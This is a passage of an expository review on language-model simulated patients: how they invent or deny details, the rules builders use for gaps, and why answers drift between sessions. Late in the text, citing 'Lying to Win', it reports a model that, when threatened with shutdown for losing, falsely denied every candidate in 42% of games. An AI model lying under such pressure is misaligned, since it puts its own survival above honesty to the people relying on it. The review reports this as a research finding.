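A simulated patient can be unconvincing without inventing anything. In *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients* (BaHammam, 2026), 41 dental students, in eight groups, interviewed two patients played by GPT-4o. BaHammam identified eight recurring faults in the 16 transcripts, most of them in manner or timing. The patients volunteered more than a real person would, especially after a vague question. They accepted dental jargon such as "parafunctional habits", and one explained the term to the students who had used it.

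Oversharing differs from invention because a simulated patient who recites the whole case after the first question may say only what is in its profile. Oversharing spoils the exercise because students no longer need to ask, while an invented detail may give them the wrong information. The two problems also need different remedies, since a fuller profile leaves less to invent but gives a talkative patient more to recite.

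Some answers have more than one fault. Students asked one simulated patient about "unusual tooth morphology", and it replied that it had none. A real patient could hardly know this without an examination, and unless the case mentioned tooth shape, the model also invented the answer.

The clearest harmful invention in these transcripts is a date of birth that did not match the patient's age. The prompt gave the age but no date of birth, and when students asked for one, the patient invented a date in November 1993. BaHammam found factually incorrect answers like this only rarely, and traced them to questions that the prompt did not explicitly address. BaHammam was the only rater and reported no rates. The study was published in 2026, but its sessions took place in the 2024–25 academic year, so it did not test 2026 models.

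*Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* (Ismail, Azman and colleagues, 2026) used dialogues written by a newer model, GPT-5, for training in Malay and English. Specialists reviewed 59,184 exchanges and gave the patients' replies an average of 4.58 out of 5. They mostly complained that patients explained too much or sounded too formal, though one patient took a nonexistent medication called "uric acid".

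This result does not measure how often agents invent details, though it looks encouraging. GPT-5 had instructions not to add clinical facts and to ask "Why do you ask?" instead. It also wrote the doctor's questions, so the dialogues lack the unexpected questions real students ask. The specialists gave each reply a single score for accuracy, completeness, clarity and naturalness, so a fluent reply with one invented symptom could still score well.

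The rating form in *VeriSim* (2026) avoids this last problem by scoring invention and realism separately. Raters answer yes or no to whether the patient mentioned a symptom that isn't in the record, and they rate realism on a five-point scale, so a patient can get full marks for natural speech even if it invented a symptom.

### What plausibility ratings miss

Raters judge an answer plausible if a patient like this might say it, but a plausible answer can still contradict a fact written into the case. One of Trewren and colleagues' trainees asked a patient about dental caps or crowns, and the patient denied having any. The case did include a crown, but only in the physical examination section, which the model could not see when it answered questions about the history. The raters accepted the answer because patients often forget dental work. That may be true, but nobody had decided that this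 patient should forget the crown.

Another patient reported taking 30 units of a long-acting insulin at night and 8 units of a fast-acting one with meals, though the case did not specify these doses. The raters found them reasonable. But the case was about managing blood sugar around an operation, where insulin doses are important. The model was allowed to invent only details that did not bear on the core of the case, and it seems to have applied that limit loosely.

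The two people who judged the additions may also have been generous. They had edited the cases, so they knew what they had meant to convey and could see how an extra detail might fit. A trainee who does not know the diagnosis may draw a different conclusion from the same detail.

None of these studies tested whether a patient would give the same invented answer again. Trewren and colleagues had four trainees question the same five patients, so their transcripts could have shown whether the insulin doses stayed the same, but the raters judged each answer on its own. BaHammam started a new chat for every group, with no record of earlier chats. Wunderlich could have described a different last vacation to each of 28 students, and a rater judging each answer separately might have found them all plausible.

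### How a question can bring on an invention

The patient can simply answer no to "Have you been on vacation recently?" "How long were you in Kenya?" is harder to answer without inventing something, because the natural reply is a length of time, which implies that the trip happened. The model can still reply that there was no trip, but the wording of the question makes that reply less likely.

*Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation* (Lan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains a serious example. GPT-3.5 played both the psychiatrist and the patients, whose profiles came from a collection of Chinese dialogues about depression. In the original dialogue, one patient had occasional urges to self-harm, but friends had intervened in time. In the simulation, the psychiatrist asked how often and in what ways the patient self-harmed, and the patient replied that it didn't happen very often, "about once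 a month or so".

The question implied that the patient was already harming themselves, and the answer confirmed this and added a frequency. This turned an urge that friends had stopped into a monthly habit, which would matter a great deal in judging the risk of suicide. Lan and colleagues call such additions "unfounded elaborations" on symptoms or events mentioned earlier. They do not count them, so the example shows how an invention can arise but not how often.

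Lan and colleagues did find that diagnosis was less accurate when models played the patients. With its memory of earlier cases switched off, the psychiatrist agent classified depression risk correctly for 28.0% of test patients from the original dialogues and 16.4% from simulated ones. Even 28.0% was a poor result, since there were only four risk levels to choose from. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited ability to describe symptoms precisely. Invention is probably only part of the cause, since the simulated patients also repeated themselves and got stuck on topics.

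A vague question can have a similar effect. BaHammam's patients never asked students to clarify unclear questions, and in a few cases they gave irrelevant answers as a result. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, the patient's personality also mattered: distracted patients with low health literacy drifted into claims that their profiles did not support, while combative ones were more likely to distort facts in their profiles.

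Models accept suggestions when playing the doctor as well as the patient. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient proposed a condition that does not exist, and the doctor models adopted it as a diagnosis in some consultations.

Researchers can test simulated patients for this weakness by asking *false-premise* questions, which assume something that the record does not contain. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included such questions in a test of simulated psychiatric patients built from real hospital records. The test used 20 cases, with 12 questions for each. Some questions were open-ended, some asked for a specific fact such as when a symptom began, and some contained a false premise. A group of language models then compared the 240 answers with the records.

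Yang and colleagues did this for four versions of the patient. The simplest had the record in its prompt. The second added instructions on how this patient's symptoms show in speech and behaviour. The third instead divided the record into topics and gave the model only the part relevant to the current question. The full version combined both changes.

| Version of the patient | Hallucination rate | Stated facts that the record supports | Realism (1–5) |
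|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 7.80% | 86.10% | 2.12 |
| With presentation instructions | 9.04% | 85.72% | 4.12 |
| With memory by topic | 4.52% | 91.64% | 3.55 |
| With both | 3.08% | 93.27% | 4.17 |

Three clinicians scored realism without knowing which version they were reading. The presentation instructions nearly doubled the realism scores, while hallucinations became slightly more common. That increase is small for a test of this size and could be chance, but realism rose without a drop in hallucinations, so a convincing patient is not necessarily an accurate one. Selecting the record by topic had a much clearer effect on hallucinations, making them less common.

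The hallucination rate covers unsupported symptoms, histories, experiences and explanations in answers to all three kinds of question. Yang and colleagues give no separate rate for questions with false premises, and that rate could be much higher. If a third of the questions had a false premise and all the hallucinations occurred there, the full version would have hallucinated on about 9% of those questions and the simplest version on about 23%. Nearly 7% of the facts stated by even the full version had no support in the record, a less favourable result than its hallucination rate.

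## Can the agent refuse, deny or stay vague instead?

A builder who doesn't want made-up details can forbid them, but the agent still has to reply when a student asks about something its profile leaves out. Builders have chosen quite different replies. Suppose Wunderlich's profile doesn't mention headaches, diabetes in his family or his last blood sugar reading, and a student asks about all three. He could say he doesn't know, deny everything, sound unsure, or make up as little as possible.

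### Four rules for the same gap

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates hospital ward rounds to train an AI tutor for medical students. Each simulated patient has a script of medical facts and one of 300 personas, which supply an occupation and a manner of speaking. The patient knows only what is in the script and must express ignorance or confusion about anything else, as in "My liver? I have no idea, I'm here because my wrist hurts." The prompt forbids made-up medical or personal details. If a student asks about the patient's job or hobbies, the patient steers the conversation back to the complaint.

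*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) tests a history-taking program on a simulated patient that denies whatever its profile leaves out. If the profile doesn't mention headaches, the patient must say there are none. If it records only a father's high blood pressure and the doctor asks about diabetes in the family, the answer is "No, not that I know of". The patient may also say that they don't recall. The patient's prompt also forbids adding information that isn't in the profile, although a denial does add information.

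In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a virtual patient for nursing students learning to explain care. They wrote in the prompt that an omitted detail is neither a negative finding nor a sign that the patient refuses to answer. The patient gives the part of the answer they know, then briefly says in everyday words that they are unsure of the rest. The patient is not allowed to decline a question just to avoid a missing detail. This rule makes sense because a patient who won't discuss alcohol seems to be hiding something.

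The simulated patient in *TeleMedBench*, a test of AI doctors in online consultations, may add a minimal detail if not knowing it would be clearly implausible. If a real person in that position might not know or remember the detail, or might not have noticed it, the patient says they don't know. The patient gives the same answer if there is any doubt. But a patient who has been complaining of itching can say whether it still itches, even if that isn't in the record. The patient may not add a whole set of symptoms just because a disease commonly causes them, and may never make up a test result.

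Under these rules, Wunderlich might answer the three questions as follows.

| Rule | Based on | Headaches? | Diabetes in the family? | Last blood sugar reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profess ignorance | He and colleagues | "No idea, I'm here about my weight." | "I have no idea." | "I have no idea." |
| Deny | Saley and colleagues | "No, I don't have any." | "No, not that I know of." | "I don't recall one." |
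| Express limited uncertainty | Cai and colleagues | "I'm not really sure." | "I'm not sure about that." | "I'm not sure about any reading." |
| Add the minimum | *TeleMedBench* | "Not at the moment." | "I don't know." | "I don't know." |

The choice of rule hardly changes the answers about blood sugar, because many real patients couldn't give the number either. It matters most for things a patient can't help knowing, such as whether his head hurts. For such questions, denying the symptom or adding the minimum sounds natural, while claiming not to know sounds odd. But only answers that express ignorance or uncertainty stay faithful to the case.

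### When silence means no

In 1978 Raymond Reiter described a form of denial by default called the *closed-world assumption*, which treats a database as complete. If a simple statement, such as "there is a Sunday flight to Lisbon", does not follow from the database, it is taken to be false. People read an airline timetable this way. A traveller who finds no Sunday flight to Lisbon concludes that there isn't one. Without the assumption, the traveller would know only that the timetable doesn't list one.

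Some parts of a patient case are meant to be complete, so anything they leave out is absent. If the symptom list is one of them, denying headaches matches what the author intended and does no harm. If the author just didn't think of headaches, the denial is an invented fact, and it becomes a false clue when the patient's disease usually causes them. The profile looks the same in both situations, so the model can't tell them apart.

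Denial can contradict the source. Wunderlich's profile includes several minor infections in recent months. If it doesn't specify which ones, neither "he had a cold" nor "he had a bladder infection" follows from it, so the rule makes him deny both. A persistent student could get him to deny every possible infection, although his profile includes several. In general, if a database contains only "P or Q", neither P nor Q follows from it. The closed-world assumption then adds "not P" and "not Q", which together contradict "P or Q".

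Saley and colleagues have some evidence on when denial is safe. Besides the denying patient, they used a "noisy" one that chose at random between giving a plausible answer consistent with the diagnosis, saying the information was unavailable, and expressing uncertainty. Six models played the doctor and ranked the likely diagnoses. A case scored 1 if the correct diagnosis came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives the models' average scores without the history-taking program's extra statistical help. The synthetic cases are 882 computer-generated profiles, and the hospital cases come from 197 real discharge notes about lung disease.

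| Model playing the doctor | Synthetic, denying | Synthetic, noisy | Hospital, denying | Hospital, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6 122B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On the synthetic cases, every model did worse with the noisy patient. On the hospital cases, the two patients were about equally hard to diagnose, and two of the larger models did slightly better with the noisy one. In a third set, 599 hospital cases of abdominal disease, Qwen3 8B's first choice was right 52% of the time with the denying patient and 64% with the noisy one.

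One possible explanation is that the denials are true for a generated profile, which lists everything its patient has, but sometimes false for a discharge note, because doctors leave things out. The comparison can't establish this, because the noisy patient's guesses fit the diagnosis and may reveal it. Such a hint helps more with the 4 candidate diseases in the abdominal set than with the 49 in the synthetic one. Comparing a patient who denies missing details with one who only says "I don't know" would avoid this problem.

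### How much a false "no" can cost

The statistical part of the history-taking program makes it possible to work out what a single wrong denial does. It scores each disease D by multiplying probabilities:

P(D | evidence) ∝ P(D | risk factors) × ∏ P(symptom present | D) × ∏ P(symptom absent | D)

The first product runs over the symptoms the patient has confirmed, and the second over those the patient has denied. A symptom the patient has neither confirmed nor denied appears in neither product.

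In one of Saley and colleagues' examples, tuberculosis causes fever with a probability of 0.765. The program gives a symptom a probability of 0.001 if the disease doesn't cause it. Suppose the doctor thinks tuberculosis and some disease that doesn't cause fever are equally likely. Whoever wrote the case forgot to mention a fever, and the patient denies having one. Multiplying the probability of tuberculosis by 0.235 and that of the other disease by 0.999, then normalizing, lowers tuberculosis from 50% to 0.235 / (0.235 + 0.999), or about 19%. If the patient had said "I don't know", it would have stayed at 50%, and if the patient had confirmed the fever, it would have risen above 99%.

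The doctor in this system is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because its prompt describes explicit denials as "valid and conclusive evidence" and forbids asking about the same topic again, even in other words. A human student might ask about the fever again later, but a patient who follows the denial rule would deny it again.

Vague answers do less damage, at least if the listener gives uncertain answers less weight. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic program that does this. A language model turns each reply into a value and one of five confidence labels, from very likely to very unlikely, and the program converts the label into a weight between 0 and 1. An answer with full weight changes the probabilities in the usual way, while one with a weight near 0 has almost no effect. "I don't think I've had a fever" would therefore affect the diagnosis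 less than a flat no.

A vague answer can still contain an invention. Saley and colleagues encourage their patient to be a little vague, for example by saying something started a few years ago, "I think". This is good advice when the profile gives a date that a real patient would have forgotten. But if the profile doesn't mention the problem at all, "a few years ago, I think" leaves only the date uncertain, and the student will still write down that the patient has the problem.

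Doctors often ask about several warning signs together, which makes a careless denial worse. In a consultation published with *TeleMedBench*, an AI doctor asked a man with a white patch on his tongue whether it was broken or bleeding, whether it felt hard, and whether he could feel a lump in his neck. He said no to all three questions, and the doctor told him he didn't need an earlier appointment. If a patient's record doesn't cover such signs, answering "none of those" leads to the same reassurance without any basis. The prompt therefore requires the patient to consider each sign separately and not deny the whole list just because the record doesn't mention it.

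### When "I don't know" is a symptom

If the simulated patient says he doesn't know whether he has a headache, the question stays open, but he may seem confused. When a man of 48 can't say whether his head hurts, or what he does for a living, a good student might start testing his memory. The case then includes a sign of confusion that its writer didn't intend, and confusion can be a serious symptom in its own right.

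Cai and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they forbid the patient to invent memory problems to cover a gap in its profile. But their rule still requires the patient to be uncertain about any missing detail, including details that everybody knows about themselves. Such gaps probably come up often, because the 30 patient profiles contain only what a textbook scenario specified. Eight nursing experts rated 40 conversations with these patients and gave them an average of 4.04 out of 5 overall. However, they judged whether the patients asked sensible questions at sensible moments, so the score is weak evidence of how believable the uncertainty was.

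Changing the subject avoids an absurd "I don't know", but it can block a good question. One of He and colleagues' simulated patients has fallen off a ladder and hurt his elbow. In his script, he is worried about how long he will be away from work. A student will naturally ask what his job is, and the answer matters because he may be able to return to a desk job sooner than to a building site. Yet the prompt gives the patient's job as an example of an irrelevant topic. The persona may even include an occupation, in which case no detail is missing.

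Students may also learn to use such answers as clues. If a simulated patient talks fluently about thirst and weight loss but says "I have no idea" about travel, the student can infer that the case author wrote nothing about travel and that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Real patients don't reveal which of their symptoms matter this way. After practising on twenty simulated patients, a student may have become better at spotting what a script leaves out than at taking a history. Flat denials make these gaps harder to spot, because the patient also says "no" about things the author deliberately ruled out.

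### Getting a model to follow the rule

All these rules depend on the model detecting when the source lacks an answer, which models often fail to do. Landwehr and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Memories for Virtual AI Characters*. Their system condensed text about a fictional character into short memories, retrieved the ones that seemed relevant to a question, and had a language model answer from them. They wanted the character to say it didn't know if the memories didn't contain the answer. A single conditional instruction to do this was unreliable, so they proposed a separate routing step.

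A model playing a lively character in a single call has to judge whether it knows the answer while it is already writing the reply. Routing separates these steps. A first call could decide only whether the retrieved facts settle the question, and the program would then send a second call a prompt either for answering from those facts or for handling a gap. The extra call takes time, and if the first model wrongly decides there is a gap, the character will plead ignorance about something it has been told.

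The four patients described above still depend on instructions in the prompt, though some of these instructions have become much longer. Cai and colleagues separated deciding from speaking, but for another purpose. One part of their system chooses whether the patient should ask the nurse something, and another words the question. The part that speaks also handles gaps. Kesmen and colleagues went further on the doctor's side. Their program commits to a diagnosis only if its calculated probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines to give one. The language model plays no part in this decision, so it can't override the threshold.

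It is hard to say whether the longer instructions work. Three judge models rated the factual accuracy of the *TeleMedBench* patient's replies at between 97.9% and 99.5%. But this measure, like the contradiction count in *Think Like a Doctor*, leaves out unrecorded details, which are what the rule about minimal details covers.

A doctor who hears "I don't know" may repeat the question or suggest a number, and a model inclined to be helpful may then give one. The prompt addresses this likely failure by telling the patient to stick to a reasonable "I don't know" even when asked again.

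### What the character could know

Some facts that the character has no way of knowing are in the source, and others are only in the model's training data. A patient who diagnoses himself or a medieval innkeeper who explains bacteria is using the second kind.

Cai and colleagues limit a simulated patient's vocabulary based on the patient's history. The patient may name an established diagnosis or medicine, but may use other professional terms only if there is evidence that somebody told them the term and that they remember it. They may not interpret test results. Under these rules, "I don't know what that means" is the correct answer to many questions that the underlying model could answer well.

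In 180 of the 579 *TeleMedBench* cases intended for publication, a parent, spouse, child or somebody else speaks for the patient. A mother can report that her son was sick twice in the night, but she may not know how his stomach feels. Such a speaker can believably say "I don't know", even about a symptom the patient could describe at once.

The builders also withhold some information from the model that plays the speaker. They give it the names and dates of medical reports and photographs but not their contents, so it can't read out a laboratory value. This is safer than giving it the value with an instruction not to mention it. Builders can't withhold the general medical knowledge that the model acquired in training, so they have to rely on instructions to control its use.

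Even a fact that the speaker is allowed to use can sound unrealistic. The man with the white patch on his tongue didn't have his biopsy report with him, but he remembered that it mentioned "saw-toothed epithelial ridges" and "a band-like lymphocytic infiltrate". Hardly any real patient would recall that. The AI doctor recognised the description, decided that a different disease was more likely and cancelled the new biopsy it had ordered. "They said it wasn't cancer, I think" would have been far more realistic and would have made the doctor's decision harder.

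### When refusing is worth it

The case for refusal is strongest when a true answer exists somewhere else. Kesmen and colleagues tested an earlier diagnostic system, MediQ, on 100 cases based on medical licensing questions, and scored it with and without the option of declining. When it could decline, it gave the right diagnosis in 37 cases, which was 84% of those it answered, so it must have answered about 44 and declined about 56. When it had to answer every case, it got 56 right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right in only 19 of the roughly 56 cases it would have declined, or about one in three.

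At this success rate, an airline's chatbot that guesses at missing rules would mislead two customers for each one it helped. It should say it doesn't have the rule and pass the customer to somebody who does. A flat denial would be no safer than any other guess, since "we don't offer that" may cost the customer a refund they're entitled to.

Even for Wunderlich's summer, where no guess could be wrong, refusing to invent an answer helps keep replies consistent. "I don't know" and "no" depend only on what the source leaves out, so if the model follows the rule, every student gets the same reply and the program doesn't have to save anything between conversations. In a graded examination, that may be worth a few unnatural replies.

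Adding the minimum doesn't have this advantage. The *TeleMedBench* patient must keep later answers consistent with any detail it has properly filled in, and must not base further inventions on that detail. But the patient works from its script and the current conversation, so it may report an itch to one doctor and deny it to the next.

The best argument against a general rule of refusal is that it treats every missing detail alike. A patient may well not know his last blood sugar reading or his grandfather's illnesses, so "I don't know" is a good answer about either. But he does know his job, his children's names and whether he is in pain. If the author hasn't supplied these, the agent has to invent them to stay believable. Denying unlisted symptoms is reasonable, but only if the author checked the list knowing that the agent would deny anything missing from it. A builder could let authors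 mark which lists are complete. If the allergy list is marked complete and the infection list isn't, the patient would deny an unlisted allergy but not an unlisted infection.

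## Why do agents contradict details they invented earlier?

If a profile doesn't specify a detail such as itching, a simulated patient can report an itch to one doctor and deny it to the next. The program samples each answer separately from several plausible ones, so the first answer can't affect the second unless the second prompt includes it.

### How often two answers disagree

Suppose that whenever a student asks Wunderlich whether he has been on vacation, the chatbot says yes with probability p and otherwise no, independently of its other answers. Two students get different answers if the first hears yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the probability that they do is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 at p = 0.3. Three students all get the same answer only if the chatbot says yes three times (0.3³ = 0.027) or no three times (0.7³ = 0.343), so the probability that at least two of them get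 different answers is 1 − 0.027 − 0.343 = 0.63.

Even a rare answer is likely to cause a contradiction in a large class. At p = 0.05, two students get different answers less than a tenth of the time. But if 28 students ask, as many as questioned the original Wunderlich, the chance that their answers don't all match is about 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. Disagreement is more likely on open questions. If answer i has probability pᵢ, two students get different answers with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², so if a trip has five equally likely destinations, they would hear different ones 80% of the time.

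The formula assumes that p is the same each time, but rewording the question can change it. Asked "Where did you go this summer?", the agent might say it took a trip with probability 0.8, while "You didn't get away this summer, did you?" might get that answer with probability 0.1. With two probabilities p and q, the chance of disagreement is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), or 0.74 in this example.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which is false when the second prompt contains the first answer. The model will then usually repeat that answer, which is what a builder wants.

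Models also favour certain answers, which can look like memory. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) describes a trick in which a model is told to imagine four numbers, then mentally shuffle and discard them, and should end up with two that match. Two-thirds of the correct answers from OpenAI's o1-mini involved the number seven. A chatbot that picked Portugal nine times out of ten would likewise give most students the same destination without any record of it, but it would probably choose Portugal for every other patient too.

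### Where the earlier answer goes missing

The model keeps no record of its own, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out, so it loses any invented detail that drops out of the prompt. A detail can drop out in several ways.

The simplest cause is a new session, such as the fresh chat that each of BaHammam's groups started with. Within a session, the program may drop older exchanges. With a limit of 12 exchanges, as in Mohta and colleagues' system, a trip mentioned in the third exchange is gone by the sixteenth unless the patient's notes include it.

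Notes and summaries also lose details, because they are written before it is clear what will matter later. "Weight loss, thirst, tiredness" is a good summary of an interview with Wunderlich, but it omits the trip to Portugal. Retrieval can also fail, for instance if the memory store records the trip as "two weeks in the Algarve" and the student asks about infections abroad.

Lastly, many systems have several parts, and the part that answers may never have received the details that another part holds. In *MedEasy*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a consultation trainer in which students question a patient, order tests and read case records. When 12 medical students tried an early prototype, one questioned a patient who denied having hypertension (high blood pressure), but the structured history later reported both hypertension and previous surgery. The student considered this a central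 difficulty rather than a superficial wording problem.

Gao and colleagues don't explain the denial, but the component that generated the reply probably lacked the relevant line of the history or didn't use it. If so, this contradiction differs from the one about Wunderlich's vacation. The hypertension was an authored fact, so the patient's "no" was wrong from the start, and storing it would only have made every later answer about the hypertension wrong too.

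In the redesigned system, all parts use a single structured record. One model sorts each question into up to three of 31 categories, such as family history, and the model that plays the patient receives only the facts filed under those categories. This removes the conflict between two versions of the case, but a wrong category can still leave the patient model without the relevant fact. When no category clearly fits, the sorting model files the question under small talk.

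### Details that nobody has asked about yet

Wunderlich's trip, like the object in the game of twenty questions, doesn't exist until somebody asks about it, so the program has no answer to lose before then. Shanahan and colleagues compare such an agent to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied the part. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which uses twenty questions as a classroom exercise, likens the game to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the answer takes shape through the questions.

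A model can't keep a choice it hasn't written down. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a model could store such a choice. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The hardware stores intermediate results for each token, but these follow entirely from the tokens and the weights, so they can't record a choice that the text leaves out. The hidden reasoning that many models write before answering could contain the choice, but many programs discard this reasoning after each turn. Newer programs that keep it help only if the model wrote the choice there.

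*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves this formally. Let H be the conversation so far and x the next question. An agent that sees nothing else draws its reply from a distribution π(reply | H, x). Suppose the agent is playing a patient with an illness of its own choosing, and both kidney stones and appendicitis fit everything in H. The student now asks whether the pain spreads to the groin, and the right answer depends on the illness. But the choice of illness appears in neither H nor x, so the distribution is the same for both. The agent therefore can't be sure of giving the right answer in both cases unless it reveals the illness in the conversation, which would spoil the exercise.

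The experiments accompanying the proof used two games. In Hangman, the model chose a secret word and a program guessed letters. In the other game, the model chose a medical condition and a program asked about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. They then chose five candidates that fit the answers so far, including the revealed secret, and asked about each one in its own branch. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and denied the other four.

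Four openly available models played 50 rounds of each game in each setup. The table gives the range of their pass rates.

| What the agent could use | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| A memory store that retrieves past statements (four products) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All of its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

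An agent that said yes to each candidate at random, one time in five, would pass about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Most of the scores in the first row are close to that.

The memory products did badly because they save what people say, and nobody had said the secret. In one round of Hangman, a product called Mem0 had stored the letters the player had guessed and the rules of the game, but not the word. Another agent's private notes included the line "Secret word: planet". Despite these scores, Mem0 could save the patient's trip to Portugal, but only after the patient has mentioned it.

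The low diagnosis figures in the last two rows, 16% and 18%, both come from Qwen3 32B, which scored no more than 20% on diagnosis in any setup. It often revealed its condition during the conversation, which counted as a failure. The other models did far better with private notes.

Commercial chatbots have the same weakness. When Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, its visible reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY. When they asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and its reasoning was now about JUNGLE. A player who couldn't see the reasoning would not have noticed the switch, because the conversation contained only six blanks and one "no".

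### Hidden changes and visible contradictions

The player didn't notice that the word had changed because none of the answers given contradicted each other. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measures this kind of change by having models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and then discarded the copy so that the question didn't affect the main game.

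When the hidden choice was a number, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed it at least once in every dialogue, and on 43% of turns, yet a judge model found no contradictions in what it told the other player. DeepSeek-V3.1 also changed its choice in every dialogue, but the judge found contradictions in 81% of them. When Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model to keep its hidden choice steadier, the changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but every dialogue still contained a visible contradiction. Training it only on correct answers to the side questions, taken from dialogues without contradictions, reduced visible contradictions to 14% of dialogues, but the hidden choice still changed on 32% of turns.

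These experiments also show that removing randomness does not solve the problem. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters each draw, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, including for GPT-4o, but the choices still changed because each turn made the prompt longer, and a different prompt can have a different most probable answer. Two students who ask about Wunderlich's vacation will seldom have typed the same conversation up to that point, so they may get different answers even at temperature zero.

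Hidden changes matter less for Wunderlich than for a game of Hangman, because nobody can catch him changing a trip he hasn't mentioned. They matter more when a detail shapes other answers before the patient mentions it, as the illness does in the diagnosis game. A student can question a patient for ten minutes and get sensible answers from somebody whose disease was never fixed. Wunderlich's case avoids this because its authors wrote his symptoms in advance.

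### When the earlier answers are still there

Keeping everything in the prompt does not guarantee consistency either, because the model still has to work out what its earlier answers imply. This can be much harder than repeating them.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode. The host thinks of a five-digit number without repeated digits, and after each guess says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. Only 27,216 such numbers exist, so a program could check after every answer which ones remained possible.

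In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number, but its answers eventually ruled out every possible number, at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685. The researchers guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. In four games, ChatGPT named a number when the researchers gave up and asked for it, and each number conflicted with at least four of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten. The games were short, so the earlier answers should have been available throughout. ChatGPT's long-term memory feature was on but didn't help.

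Five games in one language on one account are a small sample, but simulations suggest that small lapses add up quickly. A simulated host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 52% of games after four turns and 79% after five. A host that took them into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. The real games best matched a host that took them into account on about 30% of turns, although any rate up to 60% would fit.

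The puzzle is unusually demanding because every answer limits all five digits at once. Ordinary questions can also lead to contradictions if there are enough of them. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* describes a game of up to 250 yes-or-no questions in which GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 attempts. For example, models in this experiment described an object as both larger than a car and smaller than a football. A patient interview has fewer questions, and they are less closely connected, so it should produce fewer contradictions. But Wunderlich might say that he spent the first half of August in Portugal, and twenty questions later that his nausea began at his desk on the fifth. Both statements would be in the prompt, but the model would have to compare the dates to detect the contradiction.

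Writing a choice down where the model will see it again makes this comparison easier. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models name their secret object in a separate field of every reply, and kept those replies in the conversation. They then asked about each remaining candidate in a parallel copy of the conversation. Under ordinary rules, no model ever denied all the candidates. The researchers counted only these blanket denials, so a model that confirmed two objects would have passed. But when the instructions threatened the model with shutdown if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42% of games, even though the conversation included its recorded choice. Other parts of the prompt can therefore still lead a model to contradict a detail it has recorded.

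### Testing whether a patient keeps to its answers

Researchers often measure consistency by asking the same question twice in different words. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) needed such a test in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* because they compared an AI doctor with human doctors, all of whom questioned a simulated patient. If the patient's story had changed with the phrasing of the questions, some doctors would have had an easier case than others.

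The researchers sampled consultations and chose four points in each, from early to late. At each point they had a language model rephrase the doctor's question. They put the new version to a fresh copy of the patient, which received the conversation up to that point but not the patient's original answer. A physician then compared the two answers with each other and with the medical history the patient was based on.

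The two answers agreed in 99.4% of 622 pairs. The original answers matched the history in 99.3% of cases and the new ones in 99.1%. Judge models gave slightly lower figures of 98.9%, 98.5% and 97.8%.

These are excellent results for a patient that sticks to its source. We can learn little from them about invented details, because Ferber and colleagues told the patient to say it didn't know whenever the history had no answer, and excluded replies without medical content from the evaluation. The fresh copy could also read everything the patient had said earlier in the consultation, so the test didn't cover what happens in a new session.

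A builder who allows invention would need to ask about missing details in separate sessions. Suppose that in ten new sessions, seven patients say they stayed at home and three say they went away. The ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21, or 47%, disagree. With only ten sessions, this is a rough estimate of the 2p(1 − p) in the formula.

Someone also has to decide which differences count as contradictions. "Portugal" and "somewhere warm" can both be true, and so can a headache on Monday and none on Tuesday, but two weeks abroad and a summer spent entirely at home can't. A judge model can label the differences afterwards, and some systems use the same labels to reject a contradictory answer before the patient gives it.

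Answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, as when a patient with hypertension denies it to every student. Ferber and colleagues therefore also compared each answer with the history. An invented vacation can be checked against the history only for conflicts. If there are none, the tester can only compare the answer with what the patient told the previous student, so both the tester and the patient need a record of that earlier answer.

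## How does writing an invented fact back into memory work?

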